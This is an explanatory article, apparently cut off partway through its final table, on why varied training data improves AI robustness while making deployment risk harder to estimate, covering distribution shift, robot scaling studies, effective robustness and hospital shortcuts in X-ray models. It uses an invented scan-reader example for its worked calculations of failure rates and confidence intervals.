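# Laboratory and Real-World Data in AI: Why Variety Helps Training and Complicates Risk Assessment

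## What differs between the laboratory and the place where an AI system is used?

Developers train a modern AI system by fitting it to a large set of examples, rather than writing out its behaviour as rules, and then test it by counting its mistakes on other examples. In both steps somebody chooses the examples, deciding, for instance, whose questions or which hospital's scans to use, or how much light is in the room. Those choices are the system's laboratory conditions, even if no actual laboratory is involved. In deployment, which follows, real users bring real tasks and the developer no longer chooses the inputs.

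More conditions vary in deployment than in training or testing. A system trained on varied data usually copes better with this variety. But the variety also makes it hard to predict how often the system will fail, because some of the factors that affect the outcome never changed during the tests, or nobody recorded them. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI, warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the real world. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) proposes that at least part of this gap arises because test scenarios bear too little resemblance to real use. This hypothesis is broad, since a test can be unrealistic in hundreds of ways, many of which may not affect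 the outcome.

### Why laboratories hold things still

If a tester dims the lights, swaps the camera and changes the task, and a robot then drops more objects than before, nobody can tell which change was responsible. If the tester had changed only the lighting, the lighting would be the explanation. Researchers fix or narrow most variables for this reason. Doing so increases internal validity, the degree to which a study supports its explanation of the result within the setting studied. External validity is the degree to which the result holds outside that setting.

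*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the terms internal and external validity from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell and applies them to experiments in which some people get an AI tool and others do not. Internal validity suffers if the people without the tool use one anyway, or if the developer updates the model during the experiment. External validity suffers if the participants are unusually experienced with AI, or if the task is short and artificial. The paper advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of model, task and people, not about AI in general.

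Holding a variable constant is a problem only if it affects the result. A laboratory that always tests on Tuesdays, for example, probably loses nothing. But nobody has a list beforehand of which variables don't matter.

*Can animal data predict human outcome?* describes an experiment in which Crabbe and colleagues ran the same behavioural tests on mice in three North American laboratories. They standardised everything they could think of, including the supplier, the day the mice were shipped and the kind of gloves the experimenters wore. The mice still behaved differently from site to site.

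In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) simulated experiments from the published results of 440 animal studies, including 50 on cooling as a treatment for stroke in rodents. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. With 24 simulated animals in a single laboratory, it did so 48% of the time. With the same number spread over four laboratories, it did so 87% of the time. Adding more animals to the single laboratory lowered its percentage, because the interval narrowed around a result peculiar to that laboratory. The "true" effect in these simulations is itself only an average over the published studies, and experiments on rodents differ from tests of software. But the statistical point also applies to a test set of ten thousand scans from one hospital, which gives a very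 precise result for that hospital but not necessarily for others.

Voelkl and colleagues' result supports spreading a test over several sites, but it does not imply that testers should be less orderly. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* cites a mouse study in which a shared protocol substantially reduced the variation between laboratories, and an analysis of ecological experiments in which shared methods did not consistently help.

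A flaw can damage internal or external validity, depending on what the evaluators claim to have measured. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a token limit, which restricts how much text an AI agent may process in a test. If the evaluators claim to measure what the model is capable of, a tight limit makes the score wrong, which is a problem of internal validity. If they claim only to measure the model with particular supporting software and that token limit, the score is right, and the remaining question is one of external validity, namely whether users will run the agent under the same limit.

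A claim about how well an AI system performs should state the conditions it covers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this argument with driverless cars, whose developers specify an "operational design domain": the places, weather, roads and traffic in which the car is meant to drive. Claims about how the car drives outside that domain need evidence beyond a good record inside it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, apply the same reasoning to a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. A 2016 evaluation found the program highly accurate when compared with ophthalmologists' judgements. Mukundan and colleagues accept that result for the detection task, but they want separate evidence before a particular clinic uses the program to guide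 referrals, because image quality and patients may differ there and clinical context may be missing.

### Three kinds of variable

The things that might affect a test's outcome fall into three groups. Evaluators vary some on purpose and record others without varying them. The rest are unmodelled variables, which affect the outcome but which the evaluators neither varied nor recorded. The risk estimate leaves them out. The table gives one example of each group for three systems. The scan reader is a fictional program, used to keep the arithmetic simple.

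| System | Varied on purpose | Recorded but not varied | Unmodelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Topic of the question | Version of the model | The user's experience with such tools |
| Robot arm | Brightness of the room | Resolution of the camera | The camera's automatic exposure |
| Scan reader (invented) | Sharpness of the scan | Hospital that supplied the scans | Cause of the blur: a moving patient or an old machine |

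A variable's place in the table depends on the study. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) recommends deliberately varying lighting, object placement, the number of objects, surface texture and camera position. According to *RoboLight* (2026), researchers collected most existing robot datasets under stable laboratory lighting, so the light in them hardly changes.

The robot row comes from a small experiment that shows how an unmodelled variable can mislead. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) trained four control programs to make a low-cost robot arm pick up a green ball and put it in a basket. Each program made ten attempts in normal room light (about 520 lux) and ten in dim light (about 45 lux). The programs succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light. A hasty reader could mistake these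 results for evidence that the programs can work in the dark.

The recorded video points to a more mundane explanation. Although the room was 11.5 times darker, the front camera's image was only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19% darker, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. The control programs therefore received hardly any dark images, so the experiment provides very little evidence of how they handle them. Its results can't be relied on for cameras with fixed exposure, which it did not test.

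Cowling acknowledges that he only inferred the role of the camera's exposure, because he read the settings after the runs and never locked the exposure to check. With forty attempts per light level, the results are also consistent with a real change in success anywhere from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 19.

### Risk and the failure rate

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. NIST uses nearly the same definition. Severity depends on how a failure affects people. For example, a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary second scan. Testing can estimate the frequency part of risk, usually as a failure rate, which is the share of cases in which the system does a specified wrong thing.

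An overall failure rate is always an average over conditions, where a condition is one value, or one combination of values, of the things that vary. If *p(c)* is the share of cases that fall under condition *c*, and *f(c)* is the failure rate within that condition, then the overall rate *F* is

$$F = \sum_c p(c)\, f(c)$$

The invented scan reader misreads 1% of clear scans and 10% of blurred ones. Its developers test it on 900 clear scans and 100 blurred ones. They should expect 9 wrong readings among the clear scans and 10 among the blurred ones. That is 19 failures in 1,000 scans, so they report a failure rate of 1.9%.

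A clinic with older equipment then buys the program. Of every 1,000 scans there, 600 are clear and 400 are blurred. The clinic should expect 6 failures among the clear scans and 40 among the blurred, a total of 46, or 4.6%. The program does as well on each sort of scan as it did in the test, but the clinic's failure rate is about two and a half times the reported one.

### How the sum changes between test and clinic

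A distribution shift is any difference between the mix of cases in training or testing and the mix in deployment. The clinic had a covariate shift, in which the shares *p(c)* changed while the failure rates *f(c)* stayed the same. This is the easier kind to handle because an evaluator who knows the clinic's shares can recalculate the sum with them.

A conditional shift is a change in *f(c)* itself, and the invented scan reader shows how one can happen even if nobody changes the program. Suppose that blur has two causes, which the developers never told apart. The program fails on 5% of scans blurred by a moving patient and on 25% of scans blurred by an old machine. In the developers' test, three quarters of the blurred scans came from moving patients, so the failure rate on blurred scans was 10%. At the clinic, three quarters come from an old machine, so the rate is 20%. The clinic's overall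 failure rate is then 8.6%, but combining the developers' failure rates with the clinic's shares of clear and blurred scans would have given 4.6%.

The rates of 5% and 25% stayed the same. If the developers had recorded the cause of each blur, they would have had three conditions instead of two, and the whole change would count as a covariate shift. How a shift is classified therefore depends partly on what the developers record.

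*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines covariate shift more strictly, as a change in the inputs but not in the relation between an input and its correct answer. Under this definition, a fixed model's failure rate on any exact input also stays the same. But evaluators rarely work with exact inputs. They use summaries such as "blurred", which can group very different cases, so the failure rate for a summary can change when the mix of cases changes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lets the analyst choose which summary of the data to condition on. Many papers use "concept shift" or "concept drift" for roughly what is called conditional shift here, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) dates the first attempt at a common vocabulary to 2012.

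Cai and colleagues examine a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, which supplied its training data, and 61% of the time in Maryland. The drop could be due to a covariate shift, in which Maryland has more people from groups for which the model was already less accurate. Or it could be due to a conditional shift, in which people with the same demographics have different chances of having a job in the two states. Collecting more of the same data and reweighting it can help with a covariate shift, but a conditional shift may call for new data from Maryland or new variables.

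The mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes often change together. *When Shift Happens* (2025) explains that a change in one unobserved variable can alter both. The clinic's old machine would have both effects, since it produces more blurred scans and a worse kind of blur.

Covariate shifts are easier to detect than conditional shifts. A clerk could count the clinic's blurred scans in an afternoon without knowing a single diagnosis. To learn how often the program fails on those scans, the clinic needs the correct diagnoses, which may take months or never come. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) makes the general point that data can reveal a covariate shift, whereas a conditional shift is not inherently identifiable.

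Some deployment conditions never occurred in the test. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then do the same with cartoons. Such a condition has no measured *f(c)* to put into the sum and no old rate to compare with a new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of conditional shift is ill-defined in such cases.

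### Variety in training and variety in testing

The EU's AI Act separately defines training data, which developers use to fit the system, and testing data, which they use for an independent check before it goes on the market. Adding new kinds of training examples can change the failure rates *f(c)*, while adding new kinds of test examples changes only what people know about the system.

Suppose the developers of the invented scan reader obtain another 900 blurred scans. If they train the program on them, its 10% failure rate on blurred scans may well fall, though they will need other blurred scans to measure the change. If they add them to the test instead, the rate stays at 10%, but they can estimate it much more precisely. Ten failures in 100 scans are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 17%, while 100 failures in 1,000 are compatible with about 8% to 12%. The overall failure rate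 rises from 1.9% to 5.7%, because more than half of the test scans are now blurred. A buyer who compared only the two overall rates would wrongly conclude that the program had got worse.

Dividing a large dataset in two does not by itself provide both sorts of variety. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a random split of one dataset can preserve the same artefact in the training half and the test half. If most of the sick patients in the dataset were scanned on one portable machine, the hypothetical scan reader could score well on both halves by detecting traces of that machine, then make errors at a hospital that uses a different one.

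## Why does varied data make a trained system more reliable?

Training directly rewards a program only for how well it handles the training examples, so its behaviour on other cases depends heavily on what those examples had in common. If every scan in the training data comes from one hospital, the program may come to depend on features of that hospital's machines, patients or practices. Data from more places can reduce this dependence, though it sometimes creates a new one.

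### More of the later conditions are already familiar

The simplest benefit of varied data is that it covers more conditions, which can lower the failure rate in those that used to be rare or absent in training. A new condition does not have to match any of the training conditions exactly, as long as it is close to some of them. For example, a program trained on slightly blurred and badly blurred scans will probably handle moderately blurred ones.

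Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, tested how variety in training data affects programs that reconstruct medical images. An MRI scanner builds an image from many measurements, which take time to collect. In accelerated MRI, the scanner collects only some of them (a quarter, in this study), and a trained program reconstructs the image from those.

Lin and Heckel found that a program trained on both knee and brain scans did as well on each as a program trained on that one alone, even after they halved the joint training set so that it had no advantage in size. They found the same when they combined scans with two kinds of image contrast, or scans from machines with weaker and stronger magnets.

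They then tested programs on kinds of images that the training data lacked. In one experiment, they trained on knee images from six combinations of contrast and scanner, and tested on brain images. Training on all six worked better than training on the single combination that did best on brains. In their largest experiment, they trained on 13 datasets, with about 413,000 image slices, and tested on four others. The resulting programs reconstructed the outside images better than programs trained only on the brains or only on the knees in fastMRI, a large public collection, and did no worse on fastMRI itself. This comparison doesn't separate variety from quantity, because the 13 datasets together were several times larger than either part of fastMRI. On one outside dataset, the best program came close to one trained on that dataset, but often a gap remained.

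Lin and Heckel propose that a more varied training set helps because it is more likely to contain something similar to the test images. To check this, they found the most similar training image for each test image. The closer these matches were on average, the better the reconstructions.

What counts as similar depends on the task. Programs that had trained on 4,500 brain images without visible disease reconstructed diseased areas as accurately as programs that had also trained on 2,500 images with disease. A tumour is very important for a doctor's diagnosis, but it apparently makes little difference when a program only has to reconstruct the image. It would be very surprising if a program that had to make the diagnosis did equally well without training on images with disease.

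### A misleading cue fails somewhere

A program can also get the right answer for the wrong reason by relying on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, traces of the portable machine mentioned earlier predict illness only at a hospital that takes the machine to the sickest patients.

Suppose the developers of the invented scan reader begin with 400 scans from such a hospital, half from the portable machine and half from a fixed one. Ill patients appear in 180 of the 200 portable scans and 20 of the 200 fixed scans. A program that called every portable scan ill and every fixed scan healthy would be right 90% of the time. If a genuine sign of illness in the lungs gives the right answer 85% of the time, training will favour using the type of machine instead, because that produces fewer mistakes.

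The developers now add 400 scans from a second hospital. It uses its portable machine for patients whether or not they are ill, so half of the patients scanned on each machine are ill. The machine rule is right only 50% of the time at this hospital and 70% of the time across both. The sign in the lungs is still right 85% of the time, so it is now the better guide.

Real programs combine many cues instead of choosing one, and the machine is still somewhat informative in the pooled data. A program that could tell the two hospitals apart might even use the machine as a clue at the first and ignore it at the second. Variety therefore makes a spurious cue less useful but doesn't guarantee that the program will drop it. The data also has to vary in a way that weakens the spurious correlation. If the second hospital had also reserved its portable machine for the sickest patients, the developers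 would have doubled their data and left the correlation intact.

### Random variation in simulation

Collecting data in many real places is slow and expensive, whereas developers can create variety at will in a simulator. In domain randomization, they train a program in simulation while randomly varying features such as the colours of objects, the positions of the lamps and the camera, and the weight of whatever the robot has to lift. No simulator matches reality exactly. But a program that succeeds in thousands of dissimilar versions can't depend much on the details of any one of them, so it may also work under real conditions that differ from all of them.

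If developers train a simulated robot arm to lift a box and fix the coefficient of friction between gripper and box at 0.5, the program can learn to squeeze just hard enough for that value, and will drop a more slippery box. If they vary the coefficient at random between 0.3 and 0.8, the program has to learn either a firmer grip or a way of reacting when the box begins to slip. A real box with a coefficient of 0.4 then falls within the training range, even if nobody has measured its friction.

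But developers can randomize only what they think of. If the real gripper has a loose joint and the simulated ones don't, varying the friction will help only by luck. Very wide ranges of friction can also hurt, because a program that has to hold extremely slippery boxes may learn to grip so hard that it crushes fragile ones.

*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) tested how much artificial variation can help by changing the number of environments in a robot's training data and the number of altered versions of each recorded state. With ten versions of each state, the success rate under changes of camera perspective rose from 27% with 100 environments to 43% with 10,000. With 10,000 environments, it rose from 38% with five versions to 48% with twenty. These gains are real but slow, since adding 16 percentage points took a hundred times as many environments.

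Artificial variety does not always prepare a program for natural variety. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 programs that name the object in a photograph, under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise or simulated fog, while others used unaltered pictures from new sources. Programs that coped well with the artificial changes often did no better than others on the new pictures. This suggests that success on random variants in a simulator is weak evidence of success outside it. The result does not show that domain randomization fails, because the artificial changes in the study mostly altered finished photographs, which is cruder than rebuilding a whole simulated scene.

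### Robots trained in many places

Robotics researchers can vary the number of real locations used in training and test the robot in a new one. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) did this on an unusually large scale, with more than 40,000 human demonstrations and 15,000 robot attempts. In one task, the robot had to pour water from a bottle into a mug and set the bottle on a coaster. In another, it had to place a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward. People demonstrated the tasks with a hand-held gripper in up to 32 environments. The researchers then trained control programs on different numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations, and tested them in eight environments not used in training. Testers scored each attempt out of 1.

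*HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews this evidence, cites results from the pouring task, where the average score rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen. When each of the sixteen environments had four different objects instead of one, the score was almost the same, at 0.73.

Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or roughly 50 per pair. Adding environments still helped when the researchers held the total number of demonstrations constant, so the benefit did not come only from more data.

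The researchers used 32 environments, each with its own object and 50 demonstrations, and obtained success rates between 85% and 92.5% on four tasks in new environments with new objects. Four people could collect the data for two of these tasks in an afternoon. Each rate is based on only 40 attempts, and results varied considerably between environments. For pouring, the standard deviation across the eight test environments was about 19 percentage points.

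The improvement approximately followed a power law. If *S* is the score and *N* the number of training environments, objects or pairs of the two, then

$$1 - S = \beta N^{\alpha}$$

where *β* and *α* are constants fitted to the results and *α* is negative. The shortfall from a perfect score therefore shrinks as *N* grows, but ever more slowly. From this curve the researchers predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs to reach a score of 0.99 in new places. Since 32 pairs gave 0.93, the developer would have to quadruple the number of pairs to halve the remaining shortfall, more or less. The curve has only six data points and nobody in the study tested the prediction, but it suggests why variety can make a robot fairly reliable quite cheaply and very reliable only at great expense.

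The program's training data also varied beyond the 32 environments, because the part that processes images had already trained on a large collection of pictures. When the researchers trained that part from scratch, the score for pouring fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

More recent work has extended the approach to household robots. For *π0.5* (2025), researchers trained versions of a robot control model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in homes outside that data. Performance rose steadily with the number of locations. According to *HubEgo-100K*, the versions had the same number of distinct training samples, so again the gain did not come from having more samples. The 104-location version did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes. But the full training recipe also included other sources of data, and models trained without them did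 much worse, even those trained on data from the test homes.

### Robustness beyond accuracy

A program trained on varied data may do better in new conditions simply because it is more accurate overall, rather than because it copes better with change. Taori and colleagues introduced a measure called effective robustness to separate these two explanations. It is the amount by which a program's accuracy on new data exceeds what its accuracy on familiar data predicts.

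To obtain the prediction, they took 78 ordinary image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They measured each one's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test and on a test with new pictures. The two were so closely related that a line through the points (on a suitably stretched scale) predicted one from the other. If *β(x)* is the predicted accuracy on new data for a program with accuracy *x* on familiar data, then the effective robustness of a program *f* is

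$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is its accuracy on familiar data and acc₂ its accuracy on new data. Suppose that programs like the invented scan reader which are right on 95% of familiar scans are typically right on 88% of scans at a new clinic. If the invented scan reader is right on 95% of familiar scans and 91% of the clinic's, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points. Had it scored 91% at the clinic because it was also better on familiar scans, its effective robustness might be zero.

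Effective robustness can be misleading on its own. Taori and colleagues tested some programs trained on deliberately manipulated images, which had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But on average these programs were 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than comparable programs without that training. Their accuracy fell less than expected between the easy and difficult frames partly because it was lower on both.

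Training on larger and more diverse data was the only technique in the study that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were modest. Among the more accurate programs, one trained on 11,000 object categories instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and others trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Of two programs trained on the same 300 million images from Google, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2.

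CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images and their captions, collected from the web. Later studies reported that it and similar models had far greater effective robustness than standard classifiers. But those studies used ImageNet as the familiar data for every model, although the CLIP models had trained on other data.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of familiar data can change which models appear more robust. CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, appeared more robust than ImageNet models when ImageNet was the familiar data, but less robust when YFCC was. Each group appeared more robust when the data treated as familiar was actually unfamiliar to it, because its low score there produced a low prediction for the new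 data, which it easily exceeded.

Shi and colleagues therefore used two familiar tests together, one for each training set, to predict accuracy on new data. For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images, the average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. For those trained on YFCC, it fell from 2.59 points to 0.77.

Varied web data can still be useful, since a CLIP model may recognise more sketches than an ImageNet classifier does. But the CLIP model's accuracy on sketches is about what one would expect from its accuracy on the two familiar tests, so there is no need to assume it has a special ability to handle unfamiliar images. This result fits Lin and Heckel's finding that reconstruction improves with similarity between training and test images. On this view, variety helps mainly by making it more likely that new data will resemble something in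 the training set.

Some issues remain unresolved. Some ready-made CLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded kept an advantage on certain tests, including a 7.5-point lead on one. The method also requires knowing everything each model was trained on, which companies often keep private.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) challenge the value of diversity more directly in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They studied pre-training, in which a program learns from a large general dataset before it is trained on a specific task (fine-tuning). Their task was to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and they tested the program on photographs from cameras in other places.

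Pre-training on more images made the programs more robust, but adding variety without adding images mostly did not. Robustness was the same whether the researchers used many categories with few images each or fewer categories with more images each, and whether a broad category such as "dog" contained four breeds or twelve. Pre-training on inanimate objects gave the same effective robustness as pre-training on animals, although the task involved only animals.

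"Diversity" probably means something different here than in the robot results, which would otherwise be hard to reconcile with this finding. The robot researchers added new places to the training data and tested in new places. Ramanujan and colleagues added dog breeds to the pre-training data and tested on new camera locations, while the set of camera locations used for fine-tuning stayed the same. It isn't obvious why a few more breeds would prepare a program for an unfamiliar forest. Ramanujan and colleagues also relied mainly on this one task, and report that pre-training doesn't have the same effect on robustness in some others. They themselves suggest that more variety stops mattering once the pre-training data is varied enough.

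### How a second hospital can create a shortcut

Adding data from a second hospital can weaken a spurious correlation, as with the portable machine, but it can also introduce one. Suppose that 30% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 2% at another, and that the developers of the invented scan reader pool 1,000 scans from each, so that 320 of the 2,000 scans, or 16%, show pneumonia. If the program can recognise the hospital from some quirk of the image, it can raise its estimate from 16% to 30% or lower it to 2% without examining the lungs. The odds of pneumonia are 21 times as high at the first hospital as at the second.

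Suppose that a certain shadow is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If the program considers both the shadow and the hospital, it multiplies each hospital's odds of pneumonia by five. The odds become 15 to 7 at the first hospital, a probability of 68%, and 5 to 49 at the second, or 9%. The program might therefore report pneumonia in a patient at the first hospital but not in a patient at the second whose lungs look the same.

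The shortcut is statistically sound within the pooled data, so training reinforces it. But at a third hospital that has the same kind of machine as the second, and where pneumonia is as common as at the first, the program would assign a 9% probability of pneumonia to a patient whose real probability is 68%. Even at the second hospital, the shortcut makes the program more likely to miss the few patients who do have pneumonia.

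*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar real case. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a hospital network in Indiana. A program trained to recognise the source of an X-ray correctly identified more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

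They scored the pneumonia programs by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, merely ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gave 0.861. (In the invented example with 30% and 2%, ranking by hospital alone would give 0.76.)

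| Test data | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on NIH | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.695 | 0.805 |
| NIH | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | – | – | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.756 | 0.725 | 0.815 |

The program trained on both sources scored 0.931 on their pooled X-rays, but only 0.805 on one source's X-rays and 0.733 on the other's. It was hardly better at identifying ill patients from either source than a program trained on that source alone. Much of the pooled score must have come from telling the two sources apart.

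In Indiana the same program scored 0.815, well below 0.931 but above both programs trained on one source. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so its advantage over them may be due to chance. These figures show that pooling made the test result much too optimistic, but they provide no evidence that it made the program worse in Indiana.

To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Pneumonia was equally common overall in every set, but the gap between the two sources' pneumonia rates varied. When the rates were equal, the program did about as well on patients from Indiana as on the pooled test. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one source as in the other, the program scored higher on the pooled test, without a matching improvement on the Indiana patients.

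Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, later tested how often adding training data from a second hospital makes a program less accurate. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. For each label, they trained one program on data from a single hospital and another on data from that hospital plus a second, then tested both programs on both hospitals. They divided the test X-rays into four groups, ill and healthy patients at each hospital, and compared each program's accuracy on its worst group, because an average could hide that a program missed nearly all the ill patients at one hospital.

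Adding data from the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 43% of the comparisons, even though the test included that hospital. When Compton and colleagues kept the total amount of training data the same, it did so in 51%. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose for the patients whom the hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others, as expected if the program was using the shortcut.

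Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia, which is harder to detect. Compton and colleagues suggest that a program relies more on signs of which hospital the data came from when the signs of illness are weaker. The added data also tended to do more harm when the second hospital had relatively few ill patients.

### When does more variety help?

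Variety is most useful when it includes the differences the program will encounter later. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested this by further training an existing robot control program with two methods, using either up to 16 scenes containing the same object or up to eight objects with one scene each. More scenes improved success in unseen scenes by 36.5 percentage points with one method and 31 with the other. On unseen objects, however, training with scenes of the same object at first left both methods below the original program, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew. Training on more objects eventually helped with unseen objects, but the better method needed eight to outperform the original program and did worse than it with one or four.

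A small amount of variety can therefore be worse than no further training. The number of environments needed also depends on the system and the task, so the 32 that were enough for pouring water are not a general rule, especially for language-model agents, which none of these experiments tested.

Pooled data is safer when the disease being predicted is equally common in every source. Developers can arrange this by discarding records of healthy patients from the hospital where the disease is rarer until the rates match. Compton and colleagues studied 47 cases where adding a second hospital's data had made performance worse. Balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of them, but only 33 of those beat training on one hospital. Where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing made performance worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded useful data. Balancing also leaves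 other differences between the hospitals in place, and a program can still rely on them.

Training for too long can also undo some of the benefit. Lin and Heckel trained a program on one kind of brain image and tested it on knees. After about 15 passes through the training data, its results on knees began to worsen while its results on brains were still improving slightly. A developer who watched only the brain results would have had reason to continue. Similarly, the developers of the invented scan reader need scans from a third hospital, one that supplied no training data, to find out whether adding the second hospital's scans has helped elsewhere.

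## Why does the same variety make risk harder to estimate?

The developers of the invented scan reader could test it on scans from a third hospital to learn how often it fails there. But they probably want to sell it to other hospitals too, and the more those hospitals differ from one another, the less the developers can infer from the ones they have tested. Training on varied data doesn't remove this problem and can even make it worse, because people will use a program in more conditions once it works in more of them.

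### Too many combinations to test

Suppose that twelve things affect whether the invented scan reader gets a scan right, among them the patient's age, the make of the machine and the radiation dose, and that each can take three values. The number of combinations is then

$$3^{12} = 531{,}441$$

A test with 10,000 scans would cover fewer than 2% of these combinations, even if no combination occurred twice. In practice it would cover far fewer, because most of the scans would repeat the common combinations.

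This matters mainly because variables can interact. If their effects simply added up, the developers could describe every combination with 25 numbers, a baseline and two effects for each variable, and estimate them all from a modest test. But suppose the program fails on 1% of ordinary scans, 3% of low-dose scans and 3% of scans of patients with a metal implant. Each complication adds 2 percentage points, so a tester who had never seen the two together would expect a 5% failure rate when both are present. The real rate might be 30% if the program needs fine detail to tell metal from bone and a low dose removes that detail. Evaluators can choose test cases so that every pair of values occurs at least once, which takes far fewer than half a million scans, but some failures may occur only when three or four conditions coincide.

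Most untested combinations are rare, and the developers could probably ignore any one of them. Together they may matter. Suppose the test covers the conditions that make up 98% of deployment, and the program fails in 1% of those cases. The other 2% of cases could have any failure rate from 0 to 100%, so the overall failure rate *F* satisfies

$$0.98 \times 1\% \;\le\; F \;\le\; 0.98 \times 1\% + 2\%$$

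or roughly 1% to 3%. The upper end is very pessimistic, because a program will rarely fail every time in a condition merely because nobody tested it. However, the calculation also assumes that the developers know the untested share is 2%. If people keep finding new uses for the program, that share is itself a guess.

### Scans from one clinic resemble each other

Suppose the developers now test the invented scan reader at ten clinics, with 200 scans from each, and it fails on 100 of the 2,000 scans, or 5%. The usual formula for the standard error treats every scan as an independent draw. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of scans, then

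$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{2000}} \approx 0.0049$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 4% to 6%.

But the scans are not independent, because scans from one clinic come from the same machines and staff, and from similar patients. If the program misreads one scan because of a quirk in the clinic's machine, it will probably misread others for the same reason, so each additional scan from that clinic adds less information than a scan from a new clinic.

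The ten clinics' results show how serious this is. Even if the program were equally good everywhere, chance alone would make the observed rates differ, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for 200 scans per clinic. If the observed standard deviation is 3.4 points, chance can't explain all of it. Variances add, and 3.4² is roughly 3² + 1.5², so the developers can infer that the clinics' true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Call this *τ*, and let *k* be the number of clinics and *m* the number of scans from each. The standard error of the average is then

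$$SE_{\text{avg}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + p(1-p)/m}{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0009 + 0.00024}{10}} \approx 0.0107$$

This is more than twice the earlier value. The developers should also multiply by 2.26 instead of 1.96, because they are estimating the spread from only ten clinics. The interval for the average now runs from about 2.6% to 7.4%. The 2,000 scans give about as much precision as 420 independent ones would.

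An eleventh clinic that is thinking of buying the program has a different question. It wants to know its own failure rate, which may be well above or below the average. The range it needs is a prediction interval, which has to include both the uncertainty about the average and the spread between clinics:

$$p \pm 2.26\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE_{\text{avg}}^2} = 5\% \pm 7.2\%$$

The result is −2.2% to 12.2%. Since a failure rate can't be negative, the developers would report 0 to about 12%. The negative lower end shows that the normal approximation, which assumes a symmetrical bell curve, is rough near zero. With a lopsided curve that has the same average and spread but stays above zero, the middle 95% of clinics would fall between about 1% and 12%.

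More scans from the same ten clinics would hardly help, as the table shows. Its figures all assume an observed failure rate of 5% and a standard deviation of 3 points in the true rates.

| Test of the invented scan reader | Interval if scans were independent | Interval for the average clinic | Prediction interval for a new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clinics, 200 scans each | 4.0–6.0% | 2.6–7.4% | 0–12.2% |
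| 10 clinics, 2,000 scans each | 4.7–5.3% | 2.8–7.2% | 0–12.1% |
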